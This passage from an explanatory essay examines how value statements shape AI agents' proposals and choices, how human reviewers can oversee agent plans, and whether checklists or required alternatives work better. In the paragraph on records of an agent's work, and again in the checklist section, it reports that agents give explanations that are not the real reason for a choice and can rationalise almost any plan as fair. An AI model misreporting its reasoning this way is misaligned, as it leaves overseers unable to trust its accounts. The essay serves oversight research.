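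The researchers also found that when they increased the psychological reasoning in ordinary agents' prompts, the simulated people became more extreme and more alike. The variation in their values fell from 7 per cent above that of the real population to 41 per cent below it. If the same happens when agents plan, reasoning more about a value could produce several versions of one stereotyped idea.

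Neither system shows whether values are more useful in proposing or in evaluating. Finding out would take an experiment that tests all four arrangements in the table, with an evaluator that selects among proposals but cannot send comments back to the proposer.

### What ready-made options leave out

Many tests of models' values give the model a set of options to choose from. For *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 5,728 real dilemmas from advice forums on Reddit, each with two options. They asked three models to pick one option without explanation. All three tended to favour exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. Swapping the order of the options left about 92.5 per cent of the choices unchanged.

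One dilemma was whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. A model's choice showed only which of these two options it would recommend. If asked for advice without a list of options, the model might suggest spending a summer in the city first, or finding remote work. Two models that both chose the city could differ in whether they would suggest such alternatives. A model could also strongly value connection and show it mainly by suggesting ways to keep in touch with friends, which this test cannot record.

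The description of a situation affects a model's choice even when both options stay the same. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas to bring out different values. For example, they described a post containing harmful ideology either as unsafe for people or as a contested idea that opens a debate. Three small models changed their choices in 36 to 47 per cent of cases after these rewrites, compared with 18 to 22 per cent after an ordinary paraphrase.

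The researchers intended the facts to stay the same, and a separate model checked the rewritten versions. Still, "contested" and "harmful" convey different information about a post, so a changed choice is not always a mistake. The researchers also wrote the new versions to favour the option the model had rejected. The results matter for agents because an agent with an open-ended task often writes the description itself. If it first summarises the clinic's problem as "long waits", that summary may affect its later choices as well as its proposals.

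Some tests let a model choose part of the information it receives. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), a model sees two options and the names of seven information cards, chooses a few cards to open, and then picks an option. This design can show what a model looks for before it decides, but the experimenters still write the two options and determine what information the model can request.

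To test how values affect proposals, researchers could give an agent the same open-ended problem repeatedly, varying only its values, and save everything it suggests. Judges who don't know which values the agent had could then rate the suggestions. Using Sunkaraneni and colleagues' distinction, the researchers could count separately how often the agent never proposed a good option and how often it proposed one but didn't select it. Recognising a good option would be the hard part. Hidden tests can identify good options in software, but Ruth and Amir would disagree about which options are good for the clinic.

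### What a reviewer of the chosen plan can't know

Suppose the agent recommends using the empty consulting room, and a reviewer has to approve the plan. The reviewer can check whether the plan is legal, affordable and likely to shorten waits, but can't tell from it whether the agent considered numbered tickets and rejected them or never thought of them.

A finished program may reveal little about the methods an agent missed. A reviewer reading one of the conservation agents' polygon programs would see that it was short and worked, but could not tell from it that agents with a different value statement had found methods that scored 12 per cent higher on average. Liang and colleagues could see what was missing because they could compare it with the openness agents' programs.

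The remedy depends on what went wrong. If the agent proposed tickets and rejected them, the board should change how plans are evaluated, perhaps by counting fairness as well as the average wait. If the agent never proposed them, a new evaluator will help only if its comments lead to new proposals. Otherwise, the board needs to change the agent's instructions, give it different information, or ask somebody else for proposals.

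A record of the agent's work would help distinguish these cases. Gebreegziabher and colleagues recommend letting people see an agent's plans, reasoning and actions at each step, and pause it when it goes wrong. The coding agents had to write down why they chose each change over the alternatives and how their values affected the choice. But an agent's explanation may not give the real reason for its choice, as the purchases of organic milk and discounted headphones suggest. A saved list of every plan the system produced is better evidence than an explanation the agent writes afterwards.

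Even a complete list of the options an agent considered leaves out any plan it never thought of. A reviewer who suspects a gap could run the agent again with different values or a different model, or ask a person for ideas before looking at the agent's list. If a second run suggests a reasonable option that the first one missed, the first list was too short. If every run gives the same ideas, either the ideas are good or all of the agents have the same blind spot.

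### Checklists and required alternatives

The board could rely on rules instead of values. For example, it could give the agent a checklist with questions such as how a plan affects patients who speak little English, and require three alternatives before any recommendation. A reviewer can easily see whether the agent has answered every item, but can't easily tell whether a value statement has worked. A checklist may also be more predictable, since the self-transcendence statement improved performance on one task and worsened it on another, and the openness statement became less effective when the researchers reworded it.

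The web agents provide some support for this, since a concrete preference led them to a matching filter more directly than a broad value did. Master lists of objectives also helped people think of more options. A question about patients who speak little English could lead an agent to suggest an interpreter, even if it had only been trying to shorten the average wait.

However, a checklist covers only what its author thought of. If Amir writes it, it may cover duplicate typing and empty rooms but not who gets called first. Reviewers may also fail to notice what is missing from a long list, as people did with the fault trees. The agent can also answer each question without changing its plan, since if it can describe organic milk as innovative, it can probably describe almost any plan as fair.

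Requiring alternatives has a similar weakness. An agent that must offer three plans can suggest using the empty room on Mondays, on Tuesdays, or on both days. More proposals raise the chance of success only if some of them could be good. Requiring a proposal from a different source is better. If four proposals each have a 2 per cent chance of being good and a fifth has a 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one is good is 26 per cent (1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.8), compared with 9.6 per cent for five of the weaker kind. The fifth could come from Ruth or from an agent with different values.

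Alternatives also take time, and an evaluator that sometimes approves bad plans will approve more of them if it reviews more plans. The board might reasonably demand alternatives for a new booking system but not for a new sign on the door.

Checklists probably work best for known harms, because people can list them in advance. Values could be more useful for unfamiliar problems, but the experiments with agents have not tested this directly. To test it, researchers could give agents the same open-ended tasks with a value statement, a checklist, a requirement to propose alternatives, or none of these. Some tasks should involve a harm that the checklist's writer didn't foresee. The value statement should not mention that harm either, because it would then function as a checklist item.
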